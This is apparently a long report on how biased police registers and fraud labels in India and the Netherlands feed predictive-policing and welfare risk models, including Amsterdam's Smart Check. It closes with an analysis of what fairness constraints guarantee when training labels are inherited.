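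An entry also lasts because it is useful to the police. Pardhis said officers demand bribes of $250 to $1,500 and threaten to open a new record, or add to an old one, if they are not paid. The amount rises each time police detain the person. Officers guard the registers closely, which makes an entry hard to contest. Surveillance also keeps people out of steady work. Pardhis who collect waste for a living said police accuse them of theft if they find anything valuable in their bags.

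Rana, a middle-aged Pardhi man, has a record as a habitual offender. Traffic police once stopped him for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, asked for his surname and caste, then asked how he had got the motorcycle. They arrested him because they did not like his answers. He now hesitates before going to a tea stall with friends.

This evidence comes from one city and from people who oppose the registers, so it cannot show how many entries follow sweeps like the one at Kolar Road or what share of registered people are Pardhis. But the researchers heard the station head give the order, and it named a community even though the law requires an individual to be named. Santana Khanikar's 2018 study of Delhi also found that Dalit men (from castes once treated as untouchable) and Muslim men were overrepresented in such registers.

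### From paper to a national network

In 2009 the central government approved the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), which links police stations through shared software. Its core holds First Information Reports (FIRs), the formal complaints that start an investigation, together with investigation papers and final reports to the courts. States can add to it, and a senior officer in Bhopal told Bokil and colleagues that Madhya Pradesh also uses it for history sheets, fingerprints, footprints and details of accused people's relatives. Police collect the family details for their "deterrent effect".

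In the 1930s, Punjab's police rules required each station to hang up a list of its notified people, and new officers had to learn the names. With CCTNS, an officer in another district can find a history sheet without knowing anyone who wrote it. That officer will see that the person is under suspicion but may not learn the circumstances of a night in June 2019. Some states have also collected iris scans and face images, even from first-time offenders.

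Other tools can find a recorded person in a crowd. Surat's police use face-recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, and Telangana has been building a hub meant to hold a profile of every resident. A December 2025 issue of the national police academy's journal, SVPNPA (2025), includes an article by two officers on analysing CCTV with AI. If a face-recognition watch list comes from history sheets, a perfectly accurate match will still lead police to people whom an earlier officer suspected because of their community, even if the system does not record caste.

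Rana told the researchers he wished police would put cameras everywhere, because then they would know that others commit the crimes. Bokil and colleagues doubt that cameras would protect him, since police decide which footage reaches a court. In 2018 police in Khandwa arrested a Muslim man for illegally slaughtering cattle. His family said footage from a police camera near his home would clear him, but they had no way to make the prosecution produce it.

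### The Delhi crime map

The best-known Indian system for predicting crime is Delhi's Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS). According to *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India* by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, Delhi Police and an institute of the Indian space agency began developing it in 2015 to map crime hot spots and analyse criminal behaviour and suspects. The group found almost no public information about how police clean their data or check it for bias.

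Vidushi Marda, of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, and Shivangi Narayan, then a doctoral student, studied the system for *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (2020). In Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*, Marda explained that they had hoped to examine datasets, models and results, but after spending time with the police they decided to study how officers produced the data. The division they observed still made its hot-spot maps by hand, as a basis for CMAPS. Their study therefore provides evidence about the inputs but does not test an algorithm's predictions.

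In *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, published by The Polis Project, Narayan describes her 2017 fieldwork. The maps used first information reports (FIRs) and calls to the police emergency number. A call-taker wrote down the details and chose a category for the crime, and the address then had to match an entry in a location database. The database worked badly for informal settlements, whose addresses follow no standard. Some call-takers believed that people in poor areas were always fighting, and that women there reported sexual harassment mainly to teach men a lesson.

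Marda and Narayan identified three kinds of bias. Historical bias comes from past discrimination, which even accurate records reflect. Representation bias occurs when some groups appear in the data too often or too rarely. Measurement bias arises when people record the same events differently for different groups.

The study's findings suggest that the map could be distorted in opposite directions. Call-takers said that only poor people used the emergency number, which would put too many crimes in poor areas on the map. But Marda also reported that call-takers took poorer callers less seriously, which would leave crimes in those areas off it. The study did not measure which effect was larger, so it shows that the map was unreliable but not whom it harmed most.

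One officer told Narayan that Muslim areas were to blame for the city's crime. When she pointed out that those areas looked free of crime on his own maps, he replied that the residents went to steal in richer districts and did not want police attention at home. The exchange suggests that better records would not have changed his mind, because he reinterpreted the data that contradicted his prejudice. Narayan has since written a longer ethnography of the force, *Predictive Policing and The Construction of The 'Criminal'*.

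### The case for prediction

Police say they are short of staff and that software saves hours of work. Officers in Bhopal also told Bokil and colleagues that technology makes policing more accurate. Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026) make a more detailed case in *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*. Two of them teach at a management school, and Choudhary is a retired police officer. They worked with Delhi Police on a model to guide patrols against snatching and robbery.

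They trained the model on emergency calls from October 2019 to March 2021, after police had screened out pranks. Police sources told them that fewer than 15% of such calls about street crime become formal complaints (FIRs), partly because victims do not want the trouble. A model trained on FIRs would therefore miss most of these crimes. The calls also come from victims, so an officer's opinion of a community influences them less than it influences a history sheet.

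The method, kernel density estimation, places a small hill over each past crime on the map and adds the hills together. In simplified form, the estimated risk at place s and time of day t is:

f(s, t) = Σⱼ wⱼ · (1/nⱼ) · Σᵢ K(s − sᵢ) · C(t − tᵢ)

The index j runs over past weeks, and i over the nⱼ calls in week j. K is the hill in space, and C is the equivalent hill for time of day, on a circular clock so that five minutes to midnight is close to five past midnight. The program estimates each past week's weight, wⱼ, from the data. The formula does not include caste, religion or names.

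Sriram and colleagues found that risky places changed from week to week, while police patrols hardly moved. Some metro stations and temples that police considered dangerous were not, and other places needed more patrols than they got. These findings are the best argument for such a tool. At Kolar Road, a map of where cars had disappeared would have shown officers other places to go besides the Pardhi settlement.

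One reply is that some victims call the police less often than others. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar and colleagues, 2021) simulated a city using survey data from Bogotá, Colombia. When some districts reported less of their crime, the predicted hot spots shifted to districts that reported more, so some places got too few patrols and others too many. Using emergency calls thus reduces one source of bias but adds another. Pardhis who expect a beating at the station, for example, have good reason not to call.

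Senior officers dislike models that ignore what they know, so the program lets them add their own information about risky places, such as where offenders live after release. Sriram and colleagues present this feature as an advantage, but it raises another worry. If an officer took that information from history sheets, the register could raise the risk score of a Pardhi settlement even with no caste column in the data. Sriram and colleagues tested the feature only with simulated inputs, so the danger is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it.

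The published evidence about caste differs at each stage:

| Stage | What it records | Evidence on caste |
|---|---|---|
| Station registers | Habitual offenders and their associates | Entries include caste, according to Bokil and colleagues |
| CCTNS in Madhya Pradesh | Formal complaints, history sheets, family details | An officer confirmed that history sheets go in, but not which fields |
| Delhi's hand-made maps | Emergency calls and formal complaints | Marda and Narayan found prejudice in how staff handled calls |
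| The 2026 Delhi model | Date, time and place of calls | No caste field |

Critics often go further, as when Bokil and colleagues argue that since police registers feed the databases, there is "no possibility of objectivity or lack of caste bias". That is a reasonable inference about any system that scores people from their history sheets, but none of these studies shows an Indian model using caste as an input or compares a model's results by caste. Nor can anyone rule out caste as an input to CMAPS, because its planned analysis of suspects would need records about people and police have not published the details. The hot-spot model is probably less harmful to denotified communities than the registers, because it does not store a named person's past.

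### The courts and the states since 2024

In May 2024, India's Supreme Court ruled on police files known as history sheets in *Amanatullah Khan v. Commissioner of Police, Delhi*. It asked all states to make sure that officers do not open these files mechanically on innocent people from disadvantaged communities. Because police write the sheets themselves, compliance depends on whether senior officers check them.

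In *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India*, decided on 3 October 2024, India's Supreme Court held that prison rules discriminating by caste or tribe were unconstitutional. Shantha, a journalist, had reported that prison manuals in several states assigned cleaning to prisoners from low castes and cooking to those from higher ones. Some manuals also singled out members of "wandering" or "criminal" tribes, more than seventy years after the Criminal Tribes Act was repealed. The court also recognised that the category of habitual offender had been used to target denotified tribes, and told police not to arrest their members arbitrarily.

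The court left the state laws on habitual offenders in force, though open to a later challenge, and allowed prison manuals to use the term only as those laws define it. In 2007, a United Nations committee on racial discrimination had urged India to repeal the laws. In March 2025, The Hindu reported that they were still in operation in more than a dozen states and union territories.

The judges also ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers of prisoners. This will keep guards from looking up a prisoner's caste there when they assign work, but it will also keep auditors from seeing it. The court later clarified that the National Crime Records Bureau can still collect statistics on prisoners' caste. This is sensible because the statistics can reveal unequal treatment without telling guards which caste a prisoner belongs to. The order applies only to prisons, so caste entries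 remain in police station registers.

In Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, the cabinet approved a Nomadic Development Board in 2026. *UP*, an August article in Organiser, a weekly linked to the Hindu nationalist movement, presented the board as freeing communities from the "criminal tag" of 1871. Chief Minister Yogi Adityanath promised them representation, welfare and dignity. India had already removed the tag from law in 1952, but police files outlasted it, and a development board does not decide whose names police keep in a register.

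## Fraud labels in Dutch benefits administration

The Dutch tax office could treat a parent as a fraudster because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. Officials did this under ordinary law, and the courts approved for years. A parliamentary inquiry denounced the practice in December 2020, the cabinet resigned the next month, and the data-protection authority later fined the finance ministry twice. Officials also reviewed a sample of their own fraud labels to see how many they could justify.

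### All or nothing

Since 2005 the government has paid part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, and about 583,000 households receive this allowance. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that low-income families can receive up to 96% of their costs, and high-income families 33.3%. Parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution. Toeslagen, then the benefits department of the tax office, pays the allowance in advance and works out the final amount later.

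If Toeslagen found an error, such as a missing signature or a personal contribution that the parents had not fully paid, it cut the allowance for the whole year to zero and demanded all of it back. The law did not explicitly require this. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, the government's lawyer advised in 2009 that Toeslagen could reduce the allowance proportionally and should judge each case on its merits. He thought the strict reading was only "arguable", but Toeslagen chose it, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it until October 2019.

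Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €7,500 a year. It receives an allowance of €7,200 and owes the remaining €300 itself, but pays only €150. If the allowance were recalculated as 96% of what the childcare centre was actually paid, the family would have to return €144. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it had to return the full €7,200. A high-income family with the same bill and the same €150 shortfall would have to return about €2,500, because it had received a smaller allowance.

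The rule did most damage after 2013, when the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch benefits using fake addresses. Toeslagen received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing incorrect awards. It also began to stop payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare organisation was under suspicion. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, meaning that 80% of the parents would be in the wrong and 20% innocent, but the inquiry found no data behind those figures. In the CAF 11 case, Toeslagen treated parents as suspects although investigators had found no evidence of fraud at their childcare organisation.

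The Ministry of Social Affairs started a similar project against childminder centres in late 2013. Its proposal classed parents whose paperwork contained errors as "parents committing fraud", and stated that most centres had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. Parents at most centres could therefore be classed as committing fraud even if nobody had lied.

### Intent or gross negligence

Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a personal repayment plan, with instalments based on what they could afford. Toeslagen refused the plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from intent or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €300 each for the €7,200 debt. Anyone who missed payments could lose their car or home. The label of intent or gross negligence could also bar people from debt counselling, and it led other organisations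 to treat them as fraudsters.

Officials gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, often without a second assessor. A common reason was that a parent had been late to report that childcare had ended. When the finance ministry checked a random sample in 2020, it found 94% of the labels unjustified by its current criteria. In those cases, officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had never told the parent the grounds. Some of these parents may still have acted in bad faith, since a lack of evidence against them does not establish good faith. Like the findings of guilt in South Africa's medical schemes, the label recorded an official's verdict.

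The tax office may have labelled some parents without assessing their cases individually. A February 2016 memo proposed clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans by labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without checking. Amnesty International describes this as actual practice and cites the inquiry by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, but the committee called it a proposal and did not know what had become of it. The committee does mention that the tax office used a financial threshold, so Amnesty may be right about the practice even if its source does not prove the amount. With a €3,000 threshold, the low-income family in the example would get the label for its €150 shortfall and the high-income family would not.

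### The blacklist and the use of nationality

The tax office also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. It listed more than 270,000 people when the office shut it down in February 2020. In April 2022 the data-protection authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for breaking privacy law in six ways with the list, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

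The parliamentary inquiry did not cover blacklists or nationality. The data-protection authority had already investigated nationality, and published its findings in July 2020 in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It found three breaches of privacy law:

- Toeslagen kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need.
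- It used citizenship as a feature in the model that picked claims for checking.
- It used nationality to search for organised fraud. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of applications by nationality, on the theory that a rise might point to a gang. In two investigations staff pulled the records of all applicants of a particular nationality.

The authority judged the last two uses discriminatory as well as unlawful. It had first asked about nationality in 2017, when the tax office replied that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. The director of Toeslagen withdrew that answer in April 2019. In December 2021 the authority fined the ministry €2.75 million. The authority found that the model treated all Dutch citizens alike, including those with a second nationality, although news reports often describe dual nationality as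 the risk factor.

### How the risk model worked

Toeslagen's staff built the risk-classification model in 2013 for childcare and housing benefits and ran it every month until November 2019. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) described the model in a letter to parliament. Most of the training examples were claims that staff had checked by hand and marked correct or incorrect. The target label was therefore "incorrect claim", which covered claims with a forgotten form as well as claims with deliberate false statements.

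The model compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen features. For childcare, these included income, having a partner, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. The ministry's list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, adds house moves and the number of debts to Toeslagen. The model searched for cut-off values, such as a distance of 10 kilometres between home and childcare, above which claims were more often wrong. It then gave each value points on a scorecard, with more points for values that separated correct from incorrect claims more sharply. On the scorecard of May 2018, the points for having and not having Dutch citizenship differed by nine.

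The points produced a score between 0 and 1. Over 90% of claims scored below 0.2, and the average was 0.05. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that they received the top 100. But 100 a month would make only about 7,100 childcare claims from 2014 to November 2019, and the ministry later counted about 26,000, so the usual number must have been larger.

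The staff could see neither the score nor the reason for it. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. If the parent did not send them, or Toeslagen failed to file them properly, staff wrongly reduced the allowance, as the ministry acknowledges. The checked claims and their outcomes then became new training examples.

In a made-up example, staff check 100 claims from long-term residents and 100 from recent immigrants, and 20 in each group contain a real mistake. Among the other 80 in each group, 8 long-term residents and 24 immigrants do not manage to answer the letter, and staff count their claims as incorrect too. Staff therefore record 28 incorrect claims among long-term residents and 44 among immigrants. The next version of the model learns to predict more mistakes among immigrants, although both groups made the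 same number.

The agency's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined 600 childcare claims that the model had selected. Staff asked for information by letter in 448 cases and got no reply or an incomplete one in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221. The sample was chosen to cover different outcomes, so these shares do not hold for all selected claims, but they suggest that many claims may have been labelled "incorrect" because correspondence failed.

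Past repayment demands could also affect later scores. A parent who had lost a year's allowance over one missing signature was in debt to Toeslagen, and the model used outstanding debts as a feature.

The loop did not strengthen every feature. Toeslagen had included citizenship partly because of the Bulgarian gang and partly because staff had found more mistakes in non-citizens' claims. The feature lost its predictive value as the model received more examples of correct claims from non-citizens. The ministry thinks better help with the forms, including in other languages, may have contributed. Some of the training examples were randomly chosen claims, which would also have helped to correct the model. Toeslagen dropped the feature for childcare in October 2018 and for housing after April 2019.

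### Who was selected

In late 2019 officials compared the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year with everybody else's. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reprints the figures:

| | 1,000 highest scores | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Not a Dutch citizen | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| No partner | 86.9% | 14.0% |
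| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% |

Non-citizens were almost six times as likely as citizens to be in the top 1,000, although Toeslagen had removed the citizenship feature months earlier. The ministry found similar ratios for both benefits across 2015 to 2019. Other features could stand in for citizenship, such as the age of a person's citizen service number, which Toeslagen included "to determine how long someone has been in the Netherlands". The median age of this number was about two years among people selected for childcare checks and 28 years among all claimants.

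The ministry partly explains the disparities by saying that people on low incomes receive the largest allowances and so are most likely to face a large repayment. That is a reasonable explanation for the disparity by income, but the analysis did not compare citizens with non-citizens of the same income and family type, so it cannot show how much of the gap between those groups the explanation covers. The ministry did not rule out bias. It could not isolate the effect of any one feature because the weights kept changing and the features worked in combination.

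Toeslagen also passed the scores to its fraud teams, to a national programme that chose addresses for inspection, and to its own inquiries into suspected terrorist financing. Scores that estimated the risk of a mistake on a form were used as grounds for suspecting crimes. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the fraud teams' investigations did not use the model, a statement it had to correct the next year (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2022). PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), an outside investigation ordered by the ministry, concluded that sharing the scores had not directly caused cuts in benefits.

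### Where Amnesty and the officials differ

Amnesty International wrote that a family's payments were suspended as soon as the model selected them. The Dutch Ministry of Finance says this was true only of new claims, which could be held up for months. Families already receiving the allowance kept getting the old amount while staff reviewed the increase they had requested. The ministry's account is more specific, and the ministry was in a better position to know. Toeslagen did stop existing payments in its group investigations of childcare organisations, and Amnesty may have confused the two.

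Amnesty also called the model a "black box" that changed itself without programmers' instructions. The new weights did come from new examples, but analysts chose which features the model could use, and the result was a scorecard that a person could read. Toeslagen withheld the scorecard from parents and from the staff who checked their claims, so its readability did not help parents who were trying to find out what they had done wrong.

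The authority said that using citizenship was discrimination by nationality. Amnesty called it racial profiling, arguing that it reflected a belief that some nationalities are more prone to fraud. The ministry's admission that the Bulgarian case was one of its reasons for using citizenship supports Amnesty's argument. The ministry's other reason, that non-citizens struggled with the forms, would have justified offering them help.

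The agency's 2024 study found no sign that staff had treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. It compared 1,200 claims of each kind and found that staff telephoned more often and sent more reminders in the model's cases. But staff cut or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 claims that the model selected, and the comparison groups were people whom Toeslagen also considered high-risk. Matching the usual treatment is also a low standard, because the inquiry had already condemned that treatment. The study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people.

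The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were also officially recognised victims of the scandal. It was only one of several ways people came to be harmed, as Amnesty acknowledged when it called the model a small part of the affair.

### Withdrawing a label

The Dutch Ministry of Finance concluded in April 2022 that Toeslagen should not have used the model in this form. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and the Law"), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, criticised the model for having no statistical correction for bias and for confusing mistaken claims with fraudulent ones.

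This condemnation did not produce corrected labels. The meaning of an incorrect claim changed when the Council of State changed its view in October 2019 and proportionate repayment became the rule that December. A family that had left €150 unpaid would have lost its whole benefit in 2017 but only a small part of it in 2020. Partly for this reason, the agency's researchers declined to judge old files again. The ministry also could not recover the feature values for 2014, and an employee had deleted the results of the nationality queries.

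To compensate the victims, the state needed a new category, "recognised victim", and a procedure for deciding who qualified. In January 2021 the cabinet announced a fixed sum of €30,000, with more for parents with greater losses. By June that year 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received money. Amnesty International objected that a fixed sum ignored individual circumstances and did not compensate anyone for discrimination by the model.

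Many victims were still waiting for redress in February 2024, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at the second inquiry, were trying to get their children back from foster care. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying on seven people close to the scheme and on internal emails and memos, reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). If that is right, a dataset that used "recognised victim" status to correct the old fraud labels would introduce thousands of new errors.

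### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

The city of Amsterdam knew how such systems could go wrong when it developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and sent doubtful ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was meant to take over this screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. In the national register of algorithms, the city argued that the model treated people more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did.

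Amsterdam gave journalists its code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. The model used 15 features, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Staff could see how each feature contributed to a score.

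The training labels came from past investigations and recorded whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that its staff had interpreted this term subjectively. More than half of the training cases had the label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model therefore learned mainly from people who were already under suspicion.

The journalists give four ways to compare the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

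| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The first row is demographic parity. The city chose the measure in the third row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as badly off as those with a Western one. By the measure in the second row, Dutch applicants were worse off, since a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to be innocent than a flagged non-Dutch one.

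A weakness of the city's measure is that it divides false positives by the whole group, so a group with fewer people labelled innocent passes more easily. The numbers above imply that investigators considered 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group worth investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, it would have met its definition of fairness but still flagged 34% of the innocent non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of the innocent Dutch ones.

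The rates are connected by an equation. Let p be the share of a group labelled worth investigating, and TPR the share of those people whom the model flags. FDR is the second row of the table and FPR the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

If the base rate p differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot have the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and true positive rate in both. A more accurate model could narrow all three gaps, so Lighthouse goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias always makes another worse. In the equation, p comes from the investigators' labels. If investigators were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference in p is label bias.

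### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each training example counted, while leaving the labels themselves unchanged. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones as worth investigating. In the standard version of this method, each of the 60 would count as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, so the labelled cases in each group would add up to 50. Among applicants without the label, non-Western ones would count for more and Western ones for less.

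This worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flagged people who were innocent grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications, and its flags had consequences for applicants. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find something was barely different from when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to the model's low threshold, which the city could have raised, but could not explain why the bias had reversed.

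Before the pilot, caseworkers also wrongly investigated women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The first model was trained on their past investigations but was strongly biased against non-Dutch applicants, so it had not simply copied them. In the pilot, the model's errors moved back towards the caseworkers' pattern. Nobody can say whether the model did better or worse than the caseworkers would have on the same applications, because it had replaced them entirely.

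The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving Smart Check. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the system with Lighthouse and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, judged it still neither fair nor effective. Lighthouse was more sympathetic, and contrasted the city's openness with Rotterdam, which had never tested its own model for such bias. The Participation Council, an advisory body that speaks for benefit recipients, had opposed Smart Check. An objection to scoring recipients for suspicion at all would have applied even if the pilot had produced equal error rates.

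### Rules since the scandal

In 2021 Amnesty asked for a public register of government algorithms and a ban on using nationality, or stand-ins for it, to look for suspects. The register now exists and includes Smart Check. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies as high-risk the systems that authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, and requires them to be registered. Its duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Many forms of profiling remain legal. Amnesty International (2026) assessed whether risk profiling by governments, including the Dutch, Danish and French systems, complies with human-rights law, and offered arguments that lawyers and judges could use to contest it.

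The benefits agency, since renamed Dienst Toeslagen, now bases its checks on random samples. This addresses one fault of both Dutch models, which learned largely from people whom someone already had a reason to check. It also lets the agency estimate, without relying on earlier suspicions, how often citizens and non-citizens make mistakes. The estimates will still depend on what its staff record as a mistake, and a random sample can also include a parent who never answered a letter.

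## What a fairness constraint guarantees when the labels are inherited

Amsterdam tried to make Smart Check fair by changing how much each training example counted. Another method is to impose a *fairness constraint*, so that the learning algorithm looks for the most accurate rule among those that satisfy a chosen fairness measure. The algorithm calculates both accuracy and fairness from the recorded labels and groups, so the constraint's guarantee applies to people as the authority recorded them. How much it benefits the people themselves depends on how the records are wrong.

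### A record that misses some people and accuses others

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed benefit fraud. The authority has recorded 60 of the fraudsters in group 1 and 20 of those in group 0. A model that reproduces these records flags the same people. It satisfies equal opportunity, which requires equal selection rates among people with the positive label, because it flags 100% of them in both groups. But it flags 60% of the actual fraudsters in group 1 and 20% in group 0, so someone who commits fraud is three times as likely to be flagged in group 1.

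Now add 90 wrongful entries to group 1, for people who did nothing worse than leave a letter unanswered. The model reproduces those too.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 1 with wrongful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| On the record, and flagged | 20 | 60 | 150 |
| Share of recorded people flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of actual fraudsters flagged | 20% | 60% | 60% |
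| Innocent people flagged | 0 of 900 | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |

The model still passes, although 60% of the people it flags in group 1 are now innocent. It would also pass *equalized odds*, a stricter test that also compares selection rates among people without the label, because it flags nobody whom the authority left off the record. It would fail demographic parity, since it flags 15% of group 1 and 2% of group 0. But an auditor could not tell from those figures whether group 1 commits more fraud or attracts more suspicion, which is what the medical schemes and the panel in South Africa disagreed about.

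The model's score is perfect in the version without wrongful entries because the record omits the fraud that the authority overlooked. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with authorities that learn the truth only about people they select. The rate an auditor computes from such an authority's records equals the true rate multiplied by κ, the number of actual positives divided by the number of recorded ones. Here κ is 100/60 in group 1 and 100/20 in group 0, so 60% × 1.67 and 20% × 5 both come to 100%. The more of a group's cases the authority overlooks, the more the computed rate overstates the true one. To correct for this, the auditor would need to know how many people actually committed fraud, which the record does not show.

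Most models do not copy a record perfectly, and wrongful entries can then make an even-handed model look biased. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula that covers this case. Let s be the share of people on the record who really committed the act, TPR the share of actual offenders whom the model flags, and FPR the share of innocent people it flags:

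recorded true positive rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

The formula holds if the authority's mistakes fall at random within each group. Suppose a model flags 90% of offenders and 5% of innocent people in both groups. Group 0's record contains only offenders, so the recorded rate there is 90%. In group 1, s is 60/150, or 0.4, and the recorded rate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%. An auditor would conclude that the model neglects fraud in group 1. To bring group 1 up to 90% on the record, a developer would have to flag all 100 offenders and 750 of the 900 innocent people. (Cutting group 0's rate to 39% would also satisfy the constraint, by letting most of its offenders go.)

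### When a constraint undoes the bias

Much smaller errors matter too. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, flipping a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels had a sizable effect on equal opportunity. But a fairness constraint can sometimes repair such damage, and in *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved when it does.

The main example is hiring. The labels for an advantaged group are correct, but managers have marked some qualified people in a disadvantaged group as unqualified, and some members of that group may be missing from the data. The developer has only these data but wants the rule that would be most accurate on the correct labels.

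Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up a quarter of the population, the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of people in either group, and managers have mislabelled 60% of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group. Of every 100 members of that group whom the best rule would select, 80 are qualified, but managers have marked 48 of those as unqualified. Only 32 of the 100 have a positive label, so a program that minimises errors on the data rejects the entire group. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. To reject everybody in the disadvantaged group, the program would also have to reject everybody in the advantaged one, which is three times as large and has correct labels, and this would produce too many errors. Of the rules the constraint allows, the most accurate on the biased data is the one that was best on the correct labels. It satisfies the constraint because the managers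 erred at random, so the qualified people who kept their positive labels are a representative sample of all the qualified people, and the rule selects the same share of both.

The general result requires two inequalities. Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, and ν is the share of that group's positive labels that managers flipped. β₊ and β₋ are the shares of that group's qualified and unqualified members who remain in the data.

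(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In the hiring example nobody is missing, so β₊ and β₋ are both 1, and the left-hand sides come to 0.36 and 0.66. The most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint on the biased data selects nobody if the first inequality fails and everybody if the second fails. Sharma and Deshpande proved that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting. They also allowed the best rule's error rate to vary from person to person, up to a ceiling below one half.

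Other corrections are less dependable. Demographic parity can rule out the best rule when qualified people are missing from the data. If half the people in each group are qualified, but half of the disadvantaged group's qualified members are missing, a perfect rule selects a third of that group's remaining members and half of the other group, which violates parity. In Blum and Stangl's model, reweighting, the approach Amsterdam took, corrects for either mislabelling or missing people but can fail when both occur. For example, a disadvantaged group might have 400 members, 100 of them qualified, the same proportion as in the other group. If two-thirds of the unqualified people drop out of the data and managers mislabel half of the qualified ones, 50 of the remaining 200 people have positive labels. That is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing.

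Blum and Stangl assume that both groups have the same share of qualified people and that the best rule makes mistakes equally often in each. They also assume unlimited data, and a model that can use group membership or infer it. Inherited labels break several of these conditions, along with the assumption about how the bias arose:

- The advantaged group's labels must be correct. Dutch officials also recorded unproven "intent" and unanswered letters as faults in citizens' files.
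- Mislabelling may run in only one direction, from positive to negative, whereas a wrongful accusation turns a negative into a positive. A developer could turn the labels round and treat "no fraud" as the positive one, so that an accusation becomes a lost positive. But any fraud that officials overlooked in the disadvantaged group would then be a false positive.
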